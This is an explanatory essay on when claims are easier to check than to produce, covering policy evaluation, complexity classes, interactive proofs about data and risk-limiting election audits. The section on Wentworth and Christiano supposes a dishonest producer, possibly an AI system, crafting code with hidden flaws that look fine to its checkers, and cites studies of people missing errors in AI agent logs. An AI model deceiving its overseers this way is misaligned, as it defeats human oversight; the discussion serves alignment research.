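# When checking is easier than producing for empirical and policy claims

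## What it means for a claim to be easier to check than to produce

Asymmetry of verification is the gap between the effort it takes to produce an answer and the effort it takes to check one. A hard Sudoku may take an evening to solve, but a friend can check the finished grid in a minute by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Finding two 1000-digit primes from their product alone is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Internet security depends on that gap, and computer scientists have built a theory of complexity classes around gaps like it.

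*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, and harder. A crossword, like a Sudoku, is easier to check than to solve. A website such as Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see that it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing it. Some claims are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

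The website example makes checking look a little easier than it is. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not that the site keeps its users' passwords safe. How easy a check is depends on exactly what someone is claiming, and this causes most of the trouble with empirical claims.

Wei is interested in how AI systems learn. His proposed "verifier's law" is that AI systems are easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. Easy checking also matters to people who have to decide whether to believe an AI system, because they may be able to check an answer they could not have produced. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on getting AI systems to act as people intend, lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" among its five grounds for optimism. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same claim for academic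 research, though he grants exceptions. For example, it is much easier to sign your name than to work out whether a scribble is your signature.

Whether Leike is right about research depends a lot on the kind of check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. In a bounded check, a student puts a proposed solution back into the equation and sees whether the two sides agree, which even a student who could never have found the solution can do. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes a growth process, has no equation to put the answer into. It takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Osano adds that people most want AI's help with work that has no bounded check. AI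 systems now write entire policy studies, which usually need both kinds of checking.

### The four parts of an empirical claim

Suppose a city subsidises its bus fares, and two years later a consultant reports that the subsidy raised employment by 2 percent. The number of residents in work rose from 200,000 to 210,000, or 5 percent, while in a group of similar cities with no subsidy it rose by 3 percent. The consultant credits the subsidy with the remaining 2 points, about 4,000 people in work. Someone checking this claim has four things to look at.

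The arithmetic is the easiest part to check. If the consultant hands over the data and code, the checker can rerun the analysis and see whether 2 percent comes out, which is called a reproduction. This takes perhaps an afternoon and modest programming skill, but it shows only that the code produces the number. To learn whether the code does what the report describes, somebody has to read it, as in Wei's data-processing example. If the consultant hands over nothing, the checker has to rebuild the analysis from a written description, and most of the saving in effort disappears.

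A checker also has to find out whether the 200,000 and the 210,000 count what the consultant thinks they count. The city may have moved its boundary, or the statistics office may have changed its questionnaire between the two years. The checker could compare the survey with payroll tax records, but that takes permission to see them and someone who knows how the office compiles its figures. Collecting the data again would cost about as much as it did the first time.

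The consultant also assumes that, without the subsidy, employment in the city would have grown by 3 percent, as it did elsewhere. Nobody ever observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. The consultant's premise about it is an identification assumption, meaning one that turns a statistical association into a causal estimate. A checker can look at whether employment in the city grew about as fast as in the other cities before the subsidy began, or whether a large hospital opened in the same year. The checker can also swap in a different but equally defensible group of comparison cities, a kind of robustness check. Any of these checks might discredit the estimate, but the assumption could still be wrong even if it passes them all.

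The last part is whether the conclusion holds in other places and times. A council in another city wants to know whether a subsidy would work there, and perhaps whether the jobs would still exist in ten years. Finding out takes a replication, which tests the same claim with data the original study did not use. Here that means studying other cities with their own subsidies and waiting several years, so this check can easily take more work than producing the original report.

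### What a check costs

A claim is easier to check than to produce, in the sense that matters for trust, when a checker with less skill than the producer can spend much less time and money and end up with little doubt. Suppose a consultant spent three months and $150,000 producing a claim, and a checker spent one afternoon confirming only the arithmetic. The check was much faster, but it left the rest of the claim in doubt. A fair comparison includes the time and money each person spent, the skill the checker needed, and the doubt that remained.

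Achim's economic model of peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) similarly separates review depth, which is how intensely a reviewer scrutinises a paper, from verification load, which is the reviewer time this takes. A broad project can take more hours to review than a narrow one even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. Achim also cites a survey in which 46 percent of the scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

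Checking some claims takes expert skill. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes esoteric statements, which lie inside the expert's field and which a layperson can't check, from exoteric ones, which lie outside it and which a layperson may be able to check. For example, a layperson could perhaps find out whether a hospital opened in the year of the bus subsidy, but not whether the comparison cities form a valid control group. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large share of any expert's argument, so laypeople often have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the experts' track records or which side keeps leaving the other's objections unanswered. This can be reasonable, but it checks the expert rather than the claim.

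Waiting costs something too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = w × t / S

where t is the time until the truth about the outcome comes out, S is the checker's stock of relevant experience, and w is the wage that a checker with that experience commands. For a programming error that a compiler catches, t is a few milliseconds. For a venture capital investment it is years, and the cost rises in proportion even if the checker does little in the meantime, because somebody stays answerable for an undetected mistake. Experience lowers the cost only as long as wages don't outrun it: a checker with twice the experience and three times the wage costs half as much again. Catalini and colleagues posit this formula and do not estimate it from data. Still, it fits the bus subsidy in a suggestive way. The truth about the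 arithmetic comes out as soon as the code finishes running. The truth about the counterfactual never comes out directly, so t has no upper limit, and all a checker can do is gather indirect evidence.

The most detailed account of where a checker's effort goes comes from Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. To decide whether a scientific paper is reliable, a reader typically has to do some combination of the following:

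- identify the central claims;
- locate the evidence for each one;
- recover the assumptions, including those the author never wrote down;
- check that the evidence really supports the claims;
- judge whether the methods suit the question;
- keep track of the limitations and contradictions that qualify the result.

These tasks take very different amounts of effort. Reviewers can often form a first impression of whether a paper is new or important from the abstract, a figure and what they know of the field. Validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims, often takes the most effort to judge, because the reviewer has to trace long chains of reasoning. Ma attributes much of this effort to prose. Authors have something like a diagram of their argument in mind but write it as a narrative, so every reader has to reconstruct the diagram. The bus report may never state that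 the city would have grown like the others without the subsidy, so the checker has to identify that assumption before testing it.

Ma also stresses that the author structures an argument once, while every checker has to reconstruct it. If fifty councils each spend four hours on the bus report, they spend two hundred hours in total. This makes it worthwhile for the producer to supply a certificate, extra material that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests for a piece of code. Ma proposes "blueprints", maps of an argument that link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Ma presents it as a hypothesis that blueprints save reviewers time, and nobody has yet established this. A blueprint could make the consultant's assumption about the other cities easier to find, but the assumption could still be false.

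### Refuting and confirming

Checking a claim can mean trying to show that it is false or trying to show that it is true, and one can take far more work than the other. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as "every bus subsidy raises employment", but confirming it would mean examining every subsidy. An existence claim, such as "some bus subsidy has raised employment", is easier to confirm than to refute, because one good case confirms it and no number of failures conclusively refutes it.

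The consultant's claim concerns one city and one number, but it too is easier to refute than to confirm. A checker could seriously weaken it in ten minutes by finding that the formula skipped a third of the comparison cities, or that employment began growing faster there than in the other cities a year before the subsidy. No ten-minute discovery could strengthen it as much. But a broken formula shows only that the report gives no good reason to believe the 2 percent figure, and the subsidy may still have created jobs.

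Refuting a claim is often easier than confirming it, but it can still be harder than simply asserting it, which takes almost no effort. This is compatible with Brandolini's law, quoted by Wei, under which refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. A reader may need to find only one glaring falsehood to discredit an essay as a whole, but has to look up every statement to correct everything in it.

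### How much a passed check is worth

A check removes more doubt when fewer false claims pass it. Suppose 100 true claims and 100 false ones undergo a check that 95 percent of the true claims pass. If 60 percent of the false claims also pass, then 95 of the 155 claims that pass are true, so passing raises the chance that a claim is true from 50 percent to only about 61 percent. If just 5 percent of the false claims pass, then 95 of the 100 claims that pass are true, and passing raises the chance to 95 percent.

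The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds reads:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a true claim passes ÷ chance that a false claim passes)

A true claim is about 1.6 times as likely as a false one to pass the lax check (0.95/0.60) and 19 times as likely to pass the strict one (0.95/0.05). True claims pass both checks equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often false claims pass.

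The lax check is much better at refuting claims. Only 5 true claims fail it, along with 40 false ones, so a claim that fails has about an 11 percent chance of being true. Rerunning the consultant's code is a lax check. A failure would count against the 2 percent figure, but a report with badly chosen comparison cities would pass as easily as a careful one.

False-pass rates depend on who does the checking and what they have in front of them. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers using the source document alone, passages picked out by a search tool, or an explanation written by an AI model. Both aids made people faster, and their confidence stayed high. But the AI explanations made them rely more on the answers and spot fewer of the wrong ones. Checking became faster but less reliable, which would look like an improvement if only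 time were measured. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people who read a wordy log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats human oversight as one more check whose reliability somebody has to establish, which seems right given these findings.

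How far to trust a claim that passes a check also depends on how likely it was to be true beforehand, and easier production may be lowering that likelihood. Ma argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work, and that AI has weakened this filter. If only one claim in ten is true to begin with, a pass on the strict check raises belief to about 68 percent instead of 95, and a pass on the lax one raises it to about 15 percent. Reviewers are also getting harder to find. Achim cites a count from one large submission system, where reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. In Achim's model, once production becomes easy enough, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors use their reviewers as well as possible. This result assumes that editors can't see quality directly. When they can,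 easier production never reduces verified knowledge in the model and may increase it.

Several lax checks can replace a strict one if they are independent, but independence is hard to achieve. Starting from even odds, a claim would have to pass seven independent lax checks to exceed the 95 percent probability that passing a single strict check gives it. Running the same code seven times counts as only one check, and Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems verifying other AI systems' work may share their blind spots.

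## What complexity theory says about checking, and how far it carries over

The check on a finished Sudoku is as strict as possible, because no wrong grid passes. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, defines precisely which questions allow a check like this. The definition depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. Work counts as manageable, or "polynomial", if it grows like the square or the cube of the size, but not if it doubles with each added element.

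Suppose a bus company has to assign 60 trips to two depots without breaking any rule about drivers' hours, refuelling or garage space. There are 2^60 possible assignments, a little over a billion billion, so a computer trying a billion every second could take 36 years to try them all. Checking one proposed assignment only requires going through the rules once.

### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

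P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a timetable that meets every constraint?" belongs to NP, and the certificate is the timetable itself. A computer can therefore check quickly that a timetable meets every constraint, however long the timetable took to find. The same is true of assigning broadcast channels so that stations don't interfere.

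Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can work out the answer alone needs no certificate. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything more. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, call P ≠ NP a conjecture and one of the most important open problems in the theory of computation. Most computer scientists believe it because decades of searching have found no fast method for any "NP-complete" problem. These are the hardest problems in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. They include many scheduling and routing problems that companies would pay a lot to solve. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the worst cases, so a particular city's timetable may still be easy to find.

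In coNP problems, every "no" answer has a short certificate. "Is this timetable the cheapest possible?" is one example, because a single cheaper timetable proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always confirms a "yes", and most researchers believe there isn't one, though that is also unproved. Individual cases can still be easy to confirm. If forty trips are under way at 8:15 a.m., the company needs forty buses, so no timetable can work with 39.

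The claim "Some tax rule raises $50 million however firms respond" is harder still. It has the form "there exists a rule such that, for all responses, the revenue is high enough". If each of 30 firms can either stay in the city or leave, any proposed rule faces about a billion combinations of responses. Naming the rule provides only part of a certificate, because the checker must still verify that it works for all of them. One bad combination shows that the rule fails, but another rule might still work. Complexity theorists place such claims one level above NP and coNP, and each further switch between "there exists" and "for all" adds another level. They believe, again without proof, that every level is harder than the one below. A lot of policy advice has this form, although people tend to state it as if naming the rule were enough.

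### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking is not generally easier than producing. His example is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a few seconds, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The product of two large primes is a milder example, since it is easy to make but hard to recognise as having exactly two prime factors. Producing is easier in these examples because the producer can choose a convenient case, while the checker must handle any case.

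This doesn't contradict the theory of NP, because there the checker receives a certificate. Someone who hands over only the product of two primes has withheld the certificate, which is the primes themselves. With a good system of certificates, answering a question with help never takes more work than answering it alone, because the checker can ignore the help. Wentworth's argument applies when the certificate is missing or no short one exists.

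Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replies that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches. You can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler, since a twelve-inch pile is easy to make. Similarly, a checker who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

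Wentworth answers that the producer may be trying to fool the checker. A dishonest producer looks for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, so the checker never thinks of sending it back. Christiano grants that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because the defender has to search everywhere for something an attacker could have hidden in any one place. But a hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so he would use other AI systems to look for holes. Wentworth is not reassured, because if there were many flaws that people couldn't recognise even when shown them, people would mostly fail to notice this. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He points to juries, which hear each side attack the other's case and still have a reputation for getting things wrong, though their mistakes may have other causes.

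Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, though they were competent and had no reason to be lenient. Once one of them found the flaw and pointed it out, others could see it.

### Trying both on a tax proposal

Suppose the city wants to pay for its bus subsidy with a levy on employers that raises $50 million a year, and a consultant submits 200 pages of rates and exemptions. Wentworth's worry applies well here, because the exemptions may contain a loophole, and a consultant with clients among the larger employers may have put it there on purpose. The council would have to consider every combination of exemptions to be sure there is no loophole.

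Christiano's reply also partly works. The council can refuse the 200 pages and ask for a levy with one rate and no exemptions, which leaves far fewer places to hide anything. It can also pay a rival firm for every loophole it finds, and confirming a reported loophole may take only an afternoon. But the council will reject some complicated levies that would have been better, and some loopholes may remain after the rival stops finding them.

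However, no redraft of the levy would make the revenue figure obvious, because under every version it depends on how many firms would leave, cut pay or hire elsewhere. Sending work back helps when many answers would do and some of them are easy to check, as with a timetable or a tax rule. But the question of how much the subsidy raised employment has only one right answer. If a report puts the increase at 2 percent, the council can ask for better evidence, but not for a different answer that is easier to check. This seems to limit Christiano's reply more than dishonesty does, because it applies to honest consultants as well.

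Some questions don't fit the theory at all, because nobody can describe even a slow procedure for answering them. Wentworth's critics made this point about choosing a good refrigerator. A count of all the depot assignments that satisfy the rules is probably very hard to check, but you could in principle produce it by trying every assignment. No one knows a similar procedure for finding the refrigerator that is best for you by your own long-term values. The difficulty is in writing a formula that scores refrigerators correctly. If you had one, you could just score each refrigerator and buy the winner.

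"Choose a good bus network" is the same kind of problem. The council could replace it with "90 percent of residents live within 400 metres of a stop", which a computer can check against a map. But a network with one bus a day could pass that test. The check is easy because the council changed the question, and it takes judgement to decide whether the new question is a good substitute for the old one.

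### Proofs about data nobody can read in full

A checker can read a whole timetable but can only sample the large populations that most empirical claims are about, and the producer often has far more data. Biswas, Bun and colleagues, in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, describe this as a "data-poor verifier" facing a "data-rich but untrusted prover". Chiesa and Gur began the study of what the checker can gain from such a producer. In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions, using some randomness, and then accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, an honest producer can make the checker accept with high probability. If the claim is far from true, the checker rejects with high probability whatever the producer does, so the false-pass rate for such claims is low by design and the checker doesn't have to guess how honest the producer is.

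Suppose the bus company has issued N = 1,000,000 fare cards and claims that 600,000 of them are in use. The council can draw journeys at random and see which card was used for each. The number of different cards that can appear is the "support size" of the distribution of journeys. The company might also make a claim about "entropy", which measures how evenly the journeys are spread over the cards. Entropy is about 20 bits if all million cards get equal use, and falls by one bit each time the number of equally used cards halves.

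Estimating either quantity without help takes a number of samples proportional to N/log N, which is close to N. Herman and Rothblum (2022) showed in *Verifying The Unseen* that about √N samples are enough with help from an untrusted producer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the council would need about 1,000,000 journeys alone and about 1,000 with the company's help. The check is approximate, so the council might, for example, reject any claim that is wrong by more than 50,000 cards. The council also has to assume that every card in use pays for at least one journey in a million, since otherwise many cards could be in use and almost never show up.

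Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, gave a version that needs only one message each way. For the fare cards it goes roughly like this:

1. The council makes a list of cards, tossing a coin in secret for each entry. On heads it enters the card from a randomly drawn journey. On tails it enters a decoy, picked at random from all million cards.
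2. The council sends the list to the company, which has to state how often each card is used, or that it isn't used at all.
3. In the decoy test, the council checks that the company has called none of the genuine cards unused. It also checks that the decoys fall into each usage group as often as the claimed size of the group implies.
4. In the repeat test, the council draws new journeys and counts how often the genuine cards from the first list turn up again. Cards that the company described as heavily used should come back more often.

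Cards that pay for more than about one journey in a thousand get separate treatment, because the council can estimate their use by itself.

The company can't lie about the decoys alone, because it doesn't know which entries are decoys. Suppose it claims that each card in a group pays for 2 journeys in a million, but half of the genuine entries in the group are cards that pay for 1 in a million and half are cards that pay for 3. The average is still 2, so the claim passes the repeat test. But the decoy test depends on the average of 1/p, where p is the number of journeys per million that a card pays for. That average should be 1/2 but is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, so a third too many decoys land in the group. By Jensen's inequality, the averages of p and 1/p can both match the claim only if every card in the group has the same p. With enough samples, the company can pass both tests only if its claims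 are close to the truth.

### Why a thousand, and what the number leaves out

The square root comes from repeats, as in the puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. If all million cards get equal use, 1,000 journeys contain an average of 0.5 pairs paid for with the same card. If only half the cards are in use, the average is one pair. With far fewer journeys, repeats would be so rare in either case that the samples would almost always look the same. Chiesa and Gur proved that when the claim is that all the cards get equal use, no producer can reduce the number of journeys the council must sample below about √N. The council could predict an honest company's answers to its questions and write them itself, so the company's help adds nothing.

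Half an expected pair against one is too small a difference to rely on, so in practice the council would want more than 1,000 journeys. With 10,000, it would expect about 50 pairs in one case and 100 in the other, and could easily tell them apart. The logarithmic factors also matter. N/log N is about 72,000 here, not 1,000,000. If √N were multiplied by the square of the logarithm, the council's total with help would be about 190,000, which is worse than working alone. The theorem describes how the numbers grow, so the saving is certain for large enough N, but 1,000 is not a realistic budget for an audit.

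In the 2022 method, an honest producer's work grew faster than any polynomial in N, so no real company could have supplied the proof. In the 2023 method, the producer's work is close to N, which for support size and entropy is close to the work needed to find the answer.

These methods cover claims that stay true when the items swap names, such as "600,000 cards are in use". They don't cover claims like "most journeys use cards issued to poor households". *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extends the approach to a much wider class of claims, but its guarantee is weaker because it relies on cryptographic assumptions, in particular that for some functions it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output.

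The company could also provide a written certificate, such as a table of how often every card is used. The council could test the table against about 1,000 journeys, and this works for any property of the distribution, but the council then has to read a million lines. Chiesa and Gur show that the certificate's length multiplied by the number of samples can't fall below roughly the number of samples the council would need without a certificate. The council can avoid this limit in some cases by asking the company secret questions. For at least one property, a single exchange cuts the number of samples from about √N to a constant.

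Similar savings exist for a fixed data file, which is closer to what researchers deposit with a published study. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where a checker must decide whether a file of n entries satisfies a condition or is far from satisfying it. With an untrusted producer's help, the checker can do this for a wide class of conditions using about √n look-ups and about √n random samples. A file of a million entries would take about a thousand of each, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

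### Constant samples and private samples

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, object that even √N samples can be "deeply unrealistic". Their example is a customer deciding whether to buy a dataset, who would first need a large sample of it. But buyers want to know that the data are interesting, and rarely that they are spread evenly over every possible item. Interesting data are often far from even, and the number of samples needed to check that doesn't grow with N.

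Suppose that only 200,000 of the million cards are in use, all equally. In each round, the council secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a card from a random journey or from the full list. It sends the card to the company, which has to guess where it came from. The company guesses "journey" if the card is in use and "list" if it isn't, so it is right about every card from a journey and 80 percent of the cards from the list, or 90 percent overall. If all million cards were used equally, the company could do no better than chance. If passing takes at least 15 right guesses in 20 rounds, an honest company passes about 99 percent of the time, and one whose cards are all used equally passes about 2 percent of the time. So 20 journeys are enough to confirm that use is very uneven, but confirming that it is even takes at least about √N journeys.

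The company in this example knows its whole dataset. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, let the company work from samples too, and show that it needs fewer samples when the council takes more. For a million items, the company needs about 100,000 samples if the council takes about 10, but only about 1,000 if the council takes about 1,000. Canonne and colleagues also have a version in which a buyer who follows the rules learns almost nothing about the data except that the claim is true.

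The council's sample shows where real people travelled, and the protocols above send that sample to a company the council doesn't trust. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, require that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any exchange between the two sides. For protocols with one message each way, they find that strict privacy removes the advantage of secret questions, because the council's message then hardly depends on its sample. The company could nearly have written the message itself, so the council can't use it to catch the company lying. With a sample of 1,000, "strict" means that one record changes the probabilities by roughly 3 percent. Secret questions help again if one record may change them about a thousandfold, but that gives people almost no privacy. The best method known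 with public questions takes about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 journeys, even without a privacy requirement, and nobody knows whether 1,000 would be enough.

Du and colleagues also withdrew some claims from an earlier version of their paper after an anonymous reviewer found a mistake. One of their protocols revealed sampled items to the producer, which destroyed the privacy it was meant to protect.

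### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the claim being checked has an exact meaning. "600,000 cards are in use" has an exact meaning once someone specifies the dates, but "The bus network serves the city well" does not, and exchanging messages with the bus company can't give it one.

The checker also needs samples it can trust. If the company chooses which journeys to show the council, it can leave out whatever doesn't suit it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Election auditors avoid this by drawing ballots at random themselves. Canonne and colleagues suggest that when a handful of samples is enough, the producer could commit to its data in advance, so that it can't tailor the data to the questions. But the samples also have to come from the right population. Some of the 600,000 cards may belong to visitors, and some residents may own two cards or pay cash.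 Even if the council verified the number of cards almost perfectly, its figure for the number of residents who take the bus could still be far off.

Even perfect sampling lets the council check only claims about the data. The council can sample a journey from the city as it is, but nobody can sample one from the same city without the subsidy. It therefore has no genuine entries to mix with decoys, and no way to detect a consultant's error about the counterfactual. It can sample workers in the comparison cities to verify that employment there rose by 3 percent, but the consultant's identification assumption remains as uncertain as before.

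## An election result confirmed from a sample of ballots

An election result is easier to check than the consultant's report. "More people voted for A than for B" has an exact meaning, a checker can draw a fair sample from the stored ballots, and nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Many US states now use risk-limiting audits, in which officials look at randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

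The audit checks only who won, not the exact vote count. This takes much less work, because misreading a few hundred ballots out of a million rarely changes the winner.

### How the audit works

Suppose the city holds a referendum on keeping its bus subsidy. Voters cast 100,000 paper ballots, and the scanning machines report 55,000 votes for the subsidy and 45,000 against, a margin of 10 percent.

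*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how officials would check this. They start with a ballot manifest, which lists the boxes and the number of ballots in each. Then several people roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a long random number, and a published computer program turns that number into a list of ballots to pull. If the list includes ballot 254 and the first box holds 230, the auditors take the 24th ballot from the second box. Nobody can predict the list before the dice are rolled, and anyone can rerun the program afterwards to confirm it. At Georgia's audit in May 2026, twenty people each rolled a die (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*).

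The simplest kind of audit, ballot polling, uses nothing from the machines except the reported result. In *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. In the referendum, each ballot for the subsidy would multiply the score by 1.1 (1 plus the margin), and each ballot against would multiply it by 0.9 (1 minus the margin). Once the score reaches 20, the auditors stop and accept the result.

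If the first 600 ballots include 330 for the subsidy and 270 against, in line with the reported result, the score is 20.2 and the audit ends. If the ballots split evenly, the score is about 0.05 and the auditors have to keep drawing. At any point they can instead count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

### What the risk limit means

Stopping at 20 gives the audit a risk limit of 5 percent. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early, leaving the wrong outcome in place, when a full hand count would have shown a different winner. It applies to any miscount, whether caused by a software bug, a badly adjusted scanner or fraud.

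The 5 percent comes from supposing that the referendum was really a tie, which *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves is the worst case for a two-way polling audit. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9, so the score stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise the game would, on average, pay out more than it takes in. This is true however long the gambler plays, so the auditors can check the score after every ballot without weakening the guarantee. If the subsidy actually lost, the score is even less likely to reach 20.

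A 5 percent risk limit means that a wrong result passes the audit at most 5 percent of the time. People sometimes misread it as meaning that one certified result in twenty is wrong. A right result always passes, though sometimes only after a full hand count, so by the odds rule from earlier, passing multiplies the odds that a result is right by at least 20. If 99 results in 100 are right before the audit, passing raises the odds from 99 to 1 to at least 1,980 to 1.

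### How many ballots it takes

When the reported result is accurate, each ballot raises the logarithm of the score by an average of about m²/2, where m is the margin. The score has to reach 20, so at a 5 percent risk limit ballot polling takes about

n ≈ 2 ln(20) / m² ≈ 6 / m²

ballots. The number of ballots cast hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark estimate that about 97 ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10 percent risk limit. But close races take a lot of work, and an unlucky draw can take much more than the average. For Florida's 2016 presidential race, which had a margin of 1.24 percent, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives a figure of nearly 97,000 draws for a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round. A newer test cuts this by about half.

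Auditors can do much better if the machines supply a certificate. Some voting systems provide one by keeping a "cast vote record" of how they read each ballot. In the referendum, auditors would first check that the records add up to 55,000 and 45,000, then draw paper ballots at random and see whether each matches its record.

If the subsidy didn't really win, the records must overstate its lead by at least 10,000 votes. A wrong record can overstate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine reads a "no" as a "yes". At least 5,000 records, or 5 percent, must therefore be wrong. The chance of drawing 59 ballots without finding any of these errors is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent.

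The usual formula asks for slightly more:

n ≈ 6.2 / m, if no discrepancy appears

*Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* shows that without the extra ballots, a single two-vote error in the sample would force a full hand count. With them, a one-vote error adds about 1.4/m ballots to the sample and a two-vote error adds about 7/m.

At a 5 percent risk limit, the two formulas give roughly these sample sizes:

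| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 31 |
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 124 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.25% | 960,000 | 2,480 |

Published sample sizes for ballot comparison are often a little higher. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) use about 7/m in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) give around 1,200 ballots at a 1 percent margin in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*. One two-vote error would raise the required sample above 1,200.

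The records change how the sample size grows as the margin shrinks, because auditors can compare each sampled ballot with what it should show. Without them, a ballot against the subsidy is weak evidence of a wrong result, since 45 percent of ballots should be against it anyway. The auditors have to distinguish a 55–45 split from a 50–50 split, and random sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a margin a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many ballots. With the records, a correct count should produce almost no mismatches. If the margin is a tenth as large, a tenth as many errors could produce a wrong result, and finding one of them takes only ten times as many ballots.

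The auditors don't have to trust the records, but the records must be final before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, a cheat could correct only the ones the auditors are about to check. For its June 2026 audit, Georgia published a short code computed from its file of machine tallies. If anyone edited the file, the code would no longer match. The state then released the file so that anyone could recompute the code, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

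### The work outside the sample

Inspecting 62 ballots is quick, but preparing to inspect them can take a long time. Scanners in polling places shuffle the ballots to protect voters' privacy, so finding the one that matches a given record may mean searching through half a box. Preparing the manifest takes even more work. An error in it about as large as the margin can invalidate the risk limit, and officials can't copy the machines' totals, because the audit is meant to check those totals. Where voters feed their ballots straight into a scanner, somebody may have to handle every ballot just to count the sheets. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this work accounts for 95 to 99 percent of audit time in large states at moderate margins.

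They propose weighing or measuring the stacks to get rough totals, then counting a random selection of boxes exactly to test the machines' figures. In their model, this makes a comparison audit in California about 438 times faster at a 3 percent margin. They also suggest drawing a paper ballot first and then looking up its record by a number printed on the ballot, which avoids the search. But several ballots could carry the same number, leaving spare records that match no ballot and could hide false votes, so auditors also have to look for repeated numbers. The sample needed for this check grows with the square root of the total, as with the fare cards.

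Many states instead recount whole batches by hand and compare the totals with the machines' subtotals. A subtotal is a much coarser certificate than a record for each ballot, so this takes far more counting. In 2022 Georgia's auditors counted more than 231,000 ballot cards this way. Stark estimates in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* that about 1,300 would have been enough with his method, which treats each ballot as if the machine had recorded the average vote of its batch. In a batch that splits 900 to 100, every ballot is recorded as a net 0.8 votes for the leader. These made-up records are wrong about individual ballots, but they add up to the same total as the real ones. They therefore overstate the lead by the same amount, which is all the audit needs to test.

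### From Colorado in 2017 to Texas in 2026

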